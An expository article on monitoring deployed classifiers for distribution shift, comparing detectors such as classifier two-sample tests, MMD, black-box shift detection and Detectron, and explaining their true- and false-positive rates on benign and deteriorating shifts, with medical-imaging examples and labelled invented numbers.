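# True-positive and false-positive rates in monitoring for deteriorating and benign distribution shift

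## What do true and false positives mean for a shift monitor?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Some shifts make the model less accurate, while others do not affect its accuracy. A shift monitor is a procedure for deciding, from incoming data, whether to raise an alarm. Ideally, it raises one when accuracy has fallen and not otherwise.

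Researchers judge a shift monitor by its true-positive rate, the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. The false-positive rate is ambiguous because harmless cases include both unchanged data and data that have changed without hurting the model's performance. A monitor that rarely raises false alarms on unchanged data may still raise many on harmless changes.

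Much of the work on this problem comes from medicine, where models move between hospitals and errors hurt patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

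### A tumour classifier in a new hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes this case as Camelyon17-WILDS. Each input x is a 96 by 96 pixel patch from a microscope image of lymph-node tissue, and the label y indicates whether the patch contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, and researchers test the classifier on one that contributed no training data. In what follows, f is the trained classifier, P is the source distribution (the training hospitals) and Q is the deployment distribution (the new hospital).

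The new hospital's patches have labels in the benchmark, but in daily use a pathologist would have to supply them, which takes time and money. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, note that a diagnosis or outcome may arrive days, weeks or months after the prediction. The monitor therefore uses a batch of m unlabelled patches from Q, usually comparing them with held-out data from P.

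The literature sorts shifts by which part of the distribution moves.

- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs, P(x), and leaves the relation between input and label, P(y|x), as it was. A new hospital that stains its slides darker produces this kind of shift, and staining is probably the main difference between hospitals in data of this type.
- **Label shift** changes how common each label is, P(y), while tumour patches still look like tumour patches and normal ones like normal ones. A hospital that treats more advanced cases would produce it. Camelyon17-WILDS excludes it by holding the two classes in balance.
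- **Concept shift**, or concept drift, changes P(y|x), so that the same input now deserves a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern in chest X-rays that might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Real shifts often combine these types. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) treats simultaneous covariate and label shift as a separate category. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so a monitor without labels cannot detect it, and most of the methods that follow assume that P(y|x) stays fixed.

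### When a shift counts as deterioration

Let err(f; P) be the probability that f misclassifies an example from P. A shift is deteriorating when

err(f; Q) > err(f; P),

which is the definition that Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, adopt for their monitor, D3M. Many evaluations add a margin and count only losses larger than that. Every other shift is benign, including one that makes the model more accurate.

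This definition does not refer to the size of the shift. If the correct label of a patch follows from the patch by the same rule at every hospital, then there is a fixed set M of patches that f gets wrong, and the error at each hospital is the share of its patches that fall in M. The change in error is then Q(M) − P(M). Moving probability between patches outside M does not affect accuracy, and *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to explain why its own monitor, CALD, still raises false alarms. The change in error also cannot exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event.

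Suppose f fails only on out-of-focus patches, and 4% of source patches are out of focus. If the new hospital's scanner blurs 10% of patches, only 6% of the probability has moved, but the error has risen from 4% to 10%. If the new hospital instead uses a different dye, every patch changes colour and P and Q may hardly overlap, but the error stays at 4% if f's predictions don't depend on colour.

Shifts in real data can also be detectable without hurting a model's performance. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) split COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all angles, so that one half of the rotation was in the source data and the other half in the target data. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19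 arrived. Their detector flagged the change after some delay, while the classifier's average ability to separate X-rays with and without a given finding held steady.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) created a benign shift by altering the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer cancels out, so every output stayed the same up to rounding. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

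The opposite case is CIFAR-10.1, a second test set for the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, which differs from the original test set only in subtle details of how it was assembled. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, report a significant loss of accuracy on it. Yet five of the seven existing detectors they tried each raised an alarm on at most 12% of batches of 50 images.

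### How a hypothesis test becomes an alarm

Nearly all monitors are hypothesis tests. Each starts with a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may contradict. For a shift monitor, the usual null hypothesis is Q = P, which means that the new hospital's patches come from the same distribution as the old ones. The operator then picks a test statistic T, a number computed from the batch that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false. One example is the disagreement rate, the share of patches on which a second model's prediction differs from f's.

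Even without a shift, T varies from batch to batch, so the operator has to find out how much variation is normal.

1. Draw K batches of m patches from held-out source data and compute T for each.
2. Choose a significance level α, commonly 0.05 or 0.10, and set the threshold c so that only a share α of these K values lie above it.
3. Compute T for the deployment batch and raise an alarm if it exceeds c.

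Some tests instead report a p-value, which is the probability under the null hypothesis of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Raising an alarm when p is below α amounts to the same rule.

An alarm when the null hypothesis is true is a type I error, and α is the rate of such errors that the operator has agreed to accept. Failing to raise an alarm when the null hypothesis is false is a type II error. The power of the test is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false, or one minus the type II error rate. Power depends on the size of the shift, the choice of T and the batch size m, and the operator cannot set it directly. The absence of an alarm on ten patches is therefore weak evidence that the null hypothesis is true.

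The guaranteed limit on type I error is slightly higher than α because the number of calibration rounds, K, is finite. For CALD, Nguyen and colleagues prove an upper bound of α + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% with α = 0.05 and the 50 rounds they use. The bound requires the operator to fix the procedure's settings in advance, without tuning them on data known to be shifted.

A null hypothesis about performance would suit a shift monitor better than Q = P. Dolin and colleagues distinguish testing whether the data have changed, where the null hypothesis is Q = P, from testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount, where the null hypothesis is that it has not. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines harm as excessive loss relative to the model's nominal risk. Every benign shift satisfies a null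 hypothesis of this kind, so controlling type I error would also limit false alarms on benign shifts. But testing it directly requires measuring the model's performance on Q, which requires labels. Without labels, designers generally calibrate their monitors under Q = P, even when they chose T to detect harm.

### Three kinds of batch and three rates

A batch can come from the unchanged source, a benign shift or a deteriorating shift, and in each case the monitor either raises an alarm or does not.

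| Origin of the batch | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source (Q = P) | False positive | Correct |
| Benign shift (Q ≠ P, error no higher) | False positive | Correct |
| Deteriorating shift (Q ≠ P, error higher) | True positive | Miss |

Each row yields one rate, the share of its batches that end in an alarm:

- the **in-distribution false-positive rate**, Pr(T > c) for batches from P;
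- the **benign-shift false-positive rate**, Pr(T > c) for batches from a particular benign Q;
- the **true-positive rate (TPR)**, Pr(T > c) for batches from a particular deteriorating Q.

Calibration fixes only the alarm rate on source batches, because the threshold c comes from the distribution of T on those batches. Under a benign shift, T has a different distribution, which the operator has never sampled, and the share of values above c may be anything from 0 to 1. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee for D3M directly controls false alarms only when the deployment distribution equals the training distribution. They need further assumptions about the shift to prove anything about benign changes.

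The CALD experiments show how wide the gap can be. Nguyen and colleagues set CALD and 15 other detectors to a 5% false-positive rate on source data, then tested them on a shifted version of Adult Income, a dataset for predicting earnings, on which the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points. Twelve of the 15 others raised an alarm on essentially every batch. CALD stayed silent there, though not on every benign dataset in the study. For benign datasets, their results table gives the rate of correct silence under the heading "TPR", so a score of 0.00 means constant false alarms.

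Reports often omit the false-positive rate on benign shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues, for example, measure TPR@5, which they equate with statistical power. It is the share of shifted batches that a test flags when its false-positive rate on source batches is 5%. All three of their main benchmarks are harmful shifts, so a detector that responded to any change, harmful or not, could score perfectly on them.

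### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold lowers all three rates at once, so an operator can buy fewer false alarms only with more misses. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a second model disagrees with the tumour classifier on 8% of patches from the source, 12% of patches under a benign change of stain and 20% under a deteriorating change of scanner, independently from patch to patch. With batches of 50 patches, the binomial distribution gives these rates:

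| Alarm if the models disagree on at least | In-distribution false-positive rate | Benign-shift false-positive rate | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 patches | 21% | 56% | 95% |
| 8 patches | 4% | 25% | 81% |
| 10 patches | 0.6% | 7% | 56% |
| 12 patches | under 0.1% | 1% | 29% |

An operator who calibrates to α = 0.05 on source data will set the alarm threshold at 8 disagreeing patches and could truthfully report a TPR of 81% at a false-positive rate below 5%. But the same monitor raises an alarm on a quarter of the batches with the harmless new stain. To get that rate below 5% too, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 11, which would reduce the TPR to 42%.

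A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random batch from the deteriorating shift has a higher T than a random batch from the comparison group, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Another common summary is FPR95, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines as the false-positive rate at the threshold where the TPR reaches 95%. In the invented example, FPR95 is 21% if the comparison group is unchanged data and 56% if it is the new stain. An ROC curve, AUROC or FPR95 therefore means little unless the reader knows which harmless batches were used to compute it.

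One can instead set the threshold on benign batches. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial attacks (images that an attacker has altered to cause errors), reports a separate "benign false-alarm rate" on CIFAR-10.1. With that rate limited to 1%, its two detectors still caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacked batches. Setting the threshold this way requires a sample of the benign shift in advance, and it limits false alarms only for that shift. Also, *USAD* uses "benign" to mean free of attack. CIFAR-10.1 lowered the accuracy of Ginsberg and colleagues' classifier, so an alarm on it would be a true positive for a deterioration monitor.

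Each of these rates describes one decision on one batch, but a monitor that tests every day has many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Batches and single inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a related task with a similar vocabulary, used to identify individual inputs so unlike the training data that the model should decline to predict on them. A batch monitor instead helps its users decide whether to withdraw or retrain the model. Rabanser and colleagues point out that shift detection with only one example reduces to anomaly detection, and that their own method cannot determine whether a given sample is in or out of distribution.

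Outliers and distribution shift can each occur without the other. A patch with a pen mark across it is an outlier, but it isn't evidence that the hospital differs from the old ones. A new hospital might send only the kinds of patches found in the training data, but three times as many of the difficult ones. No single patch would look odd, but the classifier's error would still rise.

The rates also have different denominators. A single-input detector with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly flags 5% of source inputs. In batches of 50 independent source patches, it flags an average of 2.5 patches per batch and at least one patch in 92% of batches, so a batch monitor that raised an alarm at every flag would be useless. A batch monitor can still use single-input scores if the operator averages them over the batch and calibrates the average on source batches of the same size.

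## How do general shift detectors work, and why do harmless changes trigger them?

Many shift detectors are two-sample tests. They take one sample from P and one from Q and test the null hypothesis P = Q, without checking whether the deployed model is making more mistakes. Ginsberg and colleagues used several of these tests as baselines for their own monitor. Ginsberg's (2023) master's thesis on the same monitor, *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, describes how to run each one. Some compare the inputs themselves, and others compare numbers that the deployed model, or copies of it, compute from the inputs.

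### Detectors that compare the inputs

The classifier two-sample test works because nobody can train a classifier to tell two identical distributions apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure, which runs as follows for a batch of 50 patches from the new hospital.

1. Mark the 50 new patches with a 1 and 50 held-out source patches with a 0. These marks record only where a patch came from, so no pathologist is needed.
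2. Shuffle the 100 patches and split them into two halves.
3. Train a "domain classifier" on one half to predict the mark.
4. Count how many of the other 50 patches it assigns to the right origin.
5. Raise an alarm if the count is too high for guesswork. Under P = Q it follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and a success probability of one half, so at α = 0.05 the alarm starts at 32 correct.

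The method trains a domain classifier on half the batch, which leaves only the other half for testing. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, the chance of an alarm is 34% with 50 test patches and 86% with 200. Ginsberg considers the method unsuitable for very small batches, because a batch of ten provides only about five deployment images for training.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the domain classifier with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them:

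MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ come from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. If P = Q, the terms cancel. With a simple kernel on raw pixels, though, very different distributions of images can produce almost the same averages. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, therefore pass the images through a neural network before comparing them. They train the network on one part of the data to maximise MMD²/σ, where σ measures the sampling noise of the estimate, because this ratio largely determines the test's power in big samples.

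They then compute the MMD on the remaining data and find the threshold by permutation. If P = Q, it doesn't matter which hospital each patch came from, so they pool the patches, split them at random into two groups, recompute the MMD, and repeat this many times. The alarm goes off if the real grouping gives a larger value than a share 1 − α of the random ones. This test is closely related to the domain classifier. Liu and colleagues prove that the amount by which the classifier's accuracy exceeds one half is itself an MMD, for a kernel that depends only on which side of the decision boundary each input falls.

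H-divergence compares how hard the samples are to model. In the version that Ginsberg ran, the operator fits three variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an input into a short code and reconstruct it. One is fitted to source data, one to the deployment batch and one to an equal mixture of both. The test statistic is

loss(mixture) − min(loss(source), loss(deployment)).

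When P = Q, all three losses are equal on average. When P and Q differ, the mixture may be more varied than either distribution and so harder to reconstruct, which increases the statistic. The operator calibrates the threshold on source batches in the usual way, with 100 rounds.

### Detectors that use the deployed model

Black-box shift detection needs only the softmax outputs of the deployed model, which are the probabilities it assigns to each class. For a model with ten classes, each image becomes ten numbers. The operator takes one class at a time and compares its probabilities on the deployment batch with those on held-out source data, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

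Z = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of values at or below z.

Ten tests at the 5% level would together raise too many false alarms, so the operator applies a Bonferroni correction and raises an alarm only if the smallest of the ten p-values is below α/10, or 0.005. The correction keeps the overall false-positive rate on unchanged data to at most α however the ten tests depend on one another, but it can reduce power. For example, the two probabilities from a two-class tumour classifier add up to one, so the second KS test repeats the first, yet the correction still halves the threshold. Ginsberg also calibrates the smallest p-value on source batches.

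Relative Mahalanobis distance began as a score for single unfamiliar inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, take the features z that a network computes just before its final layer. They fit a normal distribution to the training features of each class k, with mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The Mahalanobis distance,

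MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

measures how far z lies from the class mean, relative to the usual spread in that direction. They also fit one "background" distribution to all classes together and subtract the distance to it, MD_0(z). The final score is the smallest value of MD_k(z) − MD_0(z) over the classes.

The subtraction removes the contribution of features that look the same in every class. When Ren and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, the unfamiliar images stood out in only about 120 feature directions, and the remaining directions obscured the difference. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%. Ginsberg turns this method into a batch monitor by running a KS test between the scores of the deployment batch and those of held-out source data.

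Deep-ensemble entropy uses several networks (five in Ginsberg's image experiments) trained on the same data from different random starting points. The operator averages their class probabilities for each input and computes the entropy of the average, −Σ p_c log p_c. Entropy rises as the ensemble becomes less confident, from about 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split between two classes to 0.69 for an even split. A KS test then compares the entropies on the deployment batch with those on source data.

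### An alarm can be correct and still unwanted

The classifier test, deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence have P = Q as their null hypothesis. The other detectors test whether a score has the same distribution in both samples, as it must if P = Q. Under a benign shift P and Q differ, so an alarm is a correct rejection of the null hypothesis, and it is a false positive only if the goal was to detect changes in accuracy.

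Nguyen and colleagues, in introducing D3M, criticise shift-based methods for false positives on non-deteriorating shifts. The criticism is fair if the alarm is meant to signal failure, but the tests are doing what their designers built them to do. Better statistics won't help either. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for the power of the classifier test,

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

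where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of test examples and ε is the domain classifier's accuracy above one half. The deployed model f appears nowhere in it. For any ε above zero, power approaches 100% as n grows, whether or not the difference affects f. A larger batch therefore leaves the in-distribution false-positive rate at α while pushing the benign-shift false-positive rate towards 100%.

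Suppose each input has two parts, a signal s and a noise feature u, and that both f's prediction and the correct label depend only on s. In the source data, u is independent of s and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the new hospital, a differently adjusted instrument moves the mean of u to 1, and nothing else changes. The error rate stays the same because the distribution of s has not changed.

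The best domain classifier for this shift assigns an input to the new hospital whenever u is above 0.5, and it is right 69% of the time. If training finds that rule, the classifier two-sample test raises an alarm on about 83% of batches of 50 and practically every batch of 200. Deep-kernel MMD can also raise alarms on this shift, because its training rewards any feature that separates the samples, and u is the only one that does. Black-box shift detection raises alarms only at its ordinary false-positive rate, because the distribution of f's outputs is unchanged.

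The remaining detectors fall in between. An ensemble raises no alarm if none of its members uses u, but one of them may have learned a chance association with u in training. Relative Mahalanobis distance depends on the features before the final layer, which may still contain u even though the final layer discards it. Badea and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment exploited this difference between the features and the outputs.

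Ginsberg gives a real example similar to the invented one. It uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a 5-by-5-pixel square blacked out in each corner. A simple network classified 98.48% of the original images correctly and 98.09% of the altered ones. But a KS test on the average brightness of each image, using only ten images from each set, detected the change in 98% of trials. Because accuracy fell by 0.39 percentage points, the shift is strictly deteriorating, and it counts as benign only if the operator tolerates a small drop.

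### How closely model outputs follow accuracy

The noise example might suggest monitoring the model's outputs, which can reveal a fall in accuracy if the model is calibrated. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. But a model calibrated on P may not be calibrated on Q. Ginsberg and colleagues cite a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, in which ensembles generally did best but every method's estimates got worse as the shift grew.

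Even with perfect calibration, a KS test responds to a change in either direction. If the new hospital sends clearer patches, confidence rises, entropy falls, and the detector raises an alarm even though the change is an improvement.

A change in the mix of classes can also trigger black-box shift detection, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) designed for label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They prove that, in this setting, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class proportions change, whether or not the error rate changes too. The proof requires that every class in the deployment data also appears in training and that the model's confusion matrix, its table of predicted against true classes, is invertible.

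Suppose a tumour classifier is right on 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones. If the share of tumour patches rises from 50% to 70%, the share it labels as tumour rises from 50% to 66%. A large enough batch will trigger an alarm, although the error rate stays at 10%. If the classifier were instead right on 80% of tumour patches and 95% of normal ones, the same change would raise the error rate from 12.5% to 15.5%, while a fall in the share of tumour patches from 50% to 30% would lower it to 9.5%. The detector can respond in all three cases, and the alarm alone doesn't show whether the error rate has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

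The distribution of outputs can also stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose the classifier gives the same high tumour probability to real tumours and to a staining artefact that was rare in training. If artefacts replace some of the tumours in the new hospital's patches, one for one, the distribution of softmax outputs stays the same, but each replacement adds an error. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any method that reduces many inputs to the same few numbers can miss such shifts, though they think these cases may be exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary constructs them.

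### What *Failing Loudly* compared

Black-box shift detection is an established baseline partly because of *Failing Loudly*, an early systematic comparison of general detectors by Rabanser and colleagues. They combined different ways of reducing an image to a few numbers with different two-sample tests, and tried the combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise or adversarial perturbations to the test images, rotated, moved or zoomed them, removed examples of one class, or combined such changes. Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They ran every test at α = 0.05, with batches of 10 to 10,000 images and five random splits of the data.

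The share of simulated shifts that each method detected grew steadily with the size of the batch:

| Method | 10 images | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 26% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 11% | 28% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 40% | 45% | 61% | not run |

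KS tests on the softmax outputs did best on average, even though many of the shifts violated the method's label-shift assumption. But the averages include harmful and harmless shifts, so a detector got credit for detecting either kind.

Rabanser and colleagues recognised that practitioners need to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, and proposed a check to run after an alarm. They took the deployment images that a domain classifier most confidently assigned to Q, obtained the correct labels for them, and judged the shift harmful if the deployed model's accuracy on those images was poor. They report that this check needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there were images in the sample. It still needed some labels, and they call access to them a strong assumption.

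The images that look most different are also a biased sample. In the earlier example, the hospital's scanner blurs 10% of patches instead of 4%, and the classifier fails on every blurred one. A domain classifier would pick out mainly blurred patches, so the check could show accuracy near zero when accuracy across the whole hospital had fallen only from 96% to 90%. The check can help find a weakness, but it is a poor measure of the overall drop in accuracy.

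One of the harmless shifts the detectors found was between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which researchers had generally treated as random samples from one distribution. Many of the images that stood out were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set but are more open and centred in the test set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The check with labels classed the shift as harmless.

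### Why someone might want the alarm anyway

A change can matter even if the model's accuracy hasn't fallen. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The clinic would want to know about an outbreak regardless of the error rate. It could also respond to the alarm by improving the model, because under label shift it can calculate the new class proportions from the confusion matrix and the new predictions. In the example of the tumour classifier that is right on 90% of each class, a predicted tumour share of 66% implies a true share of (0.66 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 70%. The operator can then retrain the model with the classes weighted accordingly, without labelling any new patches.

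People also monitor models for properties other than accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) separates monitoring for accuracy from monitoring for equal treatment of social groups. The thesis uses a classifier two-sample test to check whether feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, differ between groups. An investigator checking for equal treatment needs a test like this, which detects differences regardless of the model's error.

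There is also a statistical reason. The accuracy measured before deployment is a reliable estimate for new patients only if they resemble the patients in the test set. Once a general detector has shown that they don't, the hospital can no longer rely on that estimate, even if it is still correct. A domain classifier can then help locate the cause. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that its most confident predictions show which examples differ, and its internal weights can show which features do. An investigator might trace the noise feature u to the badly adjusted instrument and have it repaired before anyone trains a new model that depends on u.

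These benefits depend on someone having time to investigate each alarm. If every alarm takes the classifier out of service, a harmless change of dye disrupts the hospital as much as a real failure.

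## How do disagreement tests look for harmful shift?

Many classifiers can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on patches that resemble the training data. If two of them disagree on a patch from the new hospital, at least one is wrong, and the training data can't show which. The deployed classifier f is one of these classifiers, so its accuracy on P is weak evidence of its accuracy on such patches. A disagreement test looks for other classifiers that match f on source data but disagree with it on the deployment batch. It raises an alarm if they disagree with f more often than they would on a source batch.

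Building on this idea, Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful for a given family of models if the family contains two or more models that all have a low loss on P but are more likely to disagree on an input from Q than on one from P. Applying this definition requires no labels from Q. But disagreement is only a proxy for error, because when the models disagree, f may be the one that is right.

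In one experiment, a small neural network learned to classify handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every test angle from −5 to 85 degrees, including angles missing from the training data. A domain classifier could probably learn to detect digits rotated by 50 degrees, but a disagreement test should not flag them if every network that fits the training data classifies them the same way.

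How much the training data constrain predictions on new points also depends on which rival models the operator allows. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve. If the operator allows only straight lines, the candidates agree on all the new points, even those far from the training data. Quadratic curves that fit the training data disagree about distant points but not nearby ones, and more flexible curves disagree about both.

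Another problem, which Ginsberg points out in his thesis, is that learning to disagree on new data amounts to domain classification when the model has enough capacity. A large network could recognise the new hospital's patches by their harmless dye, reverse f's answer on all of them and keep f's answers on source patches. Disagreement tests therefore need to keep the rivals close to f.

### Training a classifier to disagree

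Ginsberg and colleagues adapted their monitor, Detectron, from Rejectron, an algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020 for classifiers that may decline to answer. Rejectron handles only two classes and has no safeguard against overfitting. It also has to train on n² + n examples when the original training set has n, or more than 90 billion for the 302,436 training patches in Camelyon17-WILDS.

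Detectron trains "constrained disagreement classifiers" to disagree with f. Each classifier, g, belongs to the same model class as f and learns from the source data with the same algorithm. It must perform about as well as f on unseen source data and, within those limits, disagree with f on as much of the deployment batch as possible.

For the source data, the operator uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards g for giving the correct label a high probability. For the batch, one might try to maximise the cross-entropy between g's output and f's prediction. But that quantity has no upper limit, so training could keep improving the objective by pushing a single probability ever closer to zero. Ginsberg and colleagues instead minimise a "disagreement cross-entropy",

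ℓ̃(x) = −1/(N − 1) × Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x),

where N is the number of classes and g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. Its lowest value is log(N − 1), which g reaches by giving f's class no probability and dividing everything equally among the others. With two classes, minimising it is the same as training g on the opposite of f's label.

Some models, such as random forests, don't learn by gradient descent on a loss. For these, the operator makes N − 1 copies of each batch input, labels each copy with a different one of the classes f didn't predict, and gives each copy a weight of 1/(N − 1).

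The full objective adds the two parts,

L = 1/(n + m) × [ Σ ℓ(x, y) over the n training examples + λ Σ ℓ̃(x) over the m batch inputs ],

with λ = 1/(m + 1). Ginsberg and colleagues justify this weight with a counting argument. Suppose g earns a reward of 1 for each training example it gets right and λ for each batch input on which it disagrees with f. With 50 batch inputs, λ is 1/51, so disagreeing on all of them earns 50/51. That is less than the reward for one training example, so g should never give up a correct answer on source data to gain disagreements.

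The argument is only a guide, because cross-entropy also depends on g's confidence, and one very confident mistake can add more to the loss than several low-confidence ones. The operator therefore also tracks g's accuracy on validation data.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, minimising the disagreement cross-entropy can fail to produce the most disagreement, even with unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity. Suppose that, at one input, the weight on agreeing with f is r times the weight on disagreeing. The best choice is to disagree whenever r is below 1. But with N classes, the loss is lowest when g gives f's class a probability of r/(1 + r) and each other class 1/((N − 1)(1 + r)). With five classes and r = 0.5, f's class gets 33% and each of the others about 17%,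 so g still agrees with f.

Marchant and colleagues replace the loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that g gives to f's class. In the same example, g still gives f's class 33%, but it may now put the other 67% on a single class and so disagree with f. The new loss allows this but doesn't require it, so the evidence that it helps comes from their experiment with Detectron. They used the UCI Heart Disease data, with five levels of severity as the classes, and repeated each test 500 times. The new loss raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 with batches of 10 patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. These figures compare shifted batches with source batches, so they don't show whether the new loss changes how often benign shifts trigger alarms. For a two-class tumour classifier, the two losses are identical.

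### Detectron from calibration to alarm

The operator first divides the labelled source data into a training set, a validation set and a held-out set, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw m patches from the held-out source set and treat them as if they were an unlabelled deployment batch.
2. Copy f's weights into a new classifier g and train it on the combined loss for at most ten epochs (passes through the data). Stop sooner if its validation accuracy falls more than five percentage points below f's.
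3. Remove from the batch every patch on which g disagrees with f.
4. Train another g to disagree on the patches that remain, and continue until there are five classifiers or no patches left. The disagreement rate φ is the share of the batch removed.
5. Repeat all of this on 100 random source batches. At α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the 100 values of φ.
6. When a deployment batch arrives, run steps 2 to 4 on it and raise an alarm if φ exceeds the threshold.

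Each new classifier receives only the leftover patches, so it has to disagree in a different way. In a test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 with up to ten classifiers, f's accuracy on the leftover images rose as the ensemble grew. The classifiers tended to remove images that f got wrong, which supports using disagreement as a sign of error.

The rate φ comes from the same patches that g trained on, so it overstates how often g would disagree with f on fresh ones. Ginsberg and colleagues considered training on half the batch and measuring disagreement on the other half. They prove that this would give a valid test for covariate shift, but it has the same weakness in small batches as the classifier two-sample test. They instead use every patch for both training and measurement, and put the source batches through the same procedure. This inflates both rates, and the test depends on the difference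 between them.

Detectron needs early stopping because a large network can memorise 50 patches. With enough training, it learns to disagree with f on all of them, wherever they came from. Disagreement then reaches 100% on both source and shifted batches, and the test can no longer distinguish them. With batches of 100 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the gap between the disagreement rates peaked after about 50 training steps, although ten were enough for an AUROC of nearly 1. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when disagreement on source data is around 50%.

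The check on validation accuracy also helps detect memorisation. A source batch contains no pattern that sets it apart from the training data, so g can disagree on it only by memorising particular patches. This tends to lower its accuracy on other source data, so a fall in validation accuracy is a sign to stop.

A second version of the test works like the deep-ensemble entropy detector, with f and the five rivals as the ensemble. If the rivals have learned to disagree with f, the average prediction moves away from f's and the entropy rises. A KS test then compares the entropies in the deployment batch with those from the calibration runs.

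The operator can't interpret the p-value from that KS test in the usual way, because the classifiers trained on the patches they are scoring, so the scores are not independent. The operator therefore also tests each calibration run against the other 99 and sets the alarm threshold at the 5th percentile of the resulting p-values. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend the entropy version because it has more power, but they consider the disagreement rate easier to interpret.

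### An invented batch of 50 patches

Suppose the new hospital sends 50 patches to the tumour classifier. The operator has already run Detectron on 100 source batches of 50. In 95 of those runs, the five rivals disagreed with f on 23 patches or fewer, so the threshold is 23/50, or 46%.

The operator now trains five rivals on the new batch. The first disagrees with f on 14 of the 50 patches, and the second on 7 of the remaining 36. The other three disagree on 4, 2 and 1 more. Together they remove 28 patches, so φ is 56% and the monitor raises an alarm. If they had removed 22, it would not have raised one.

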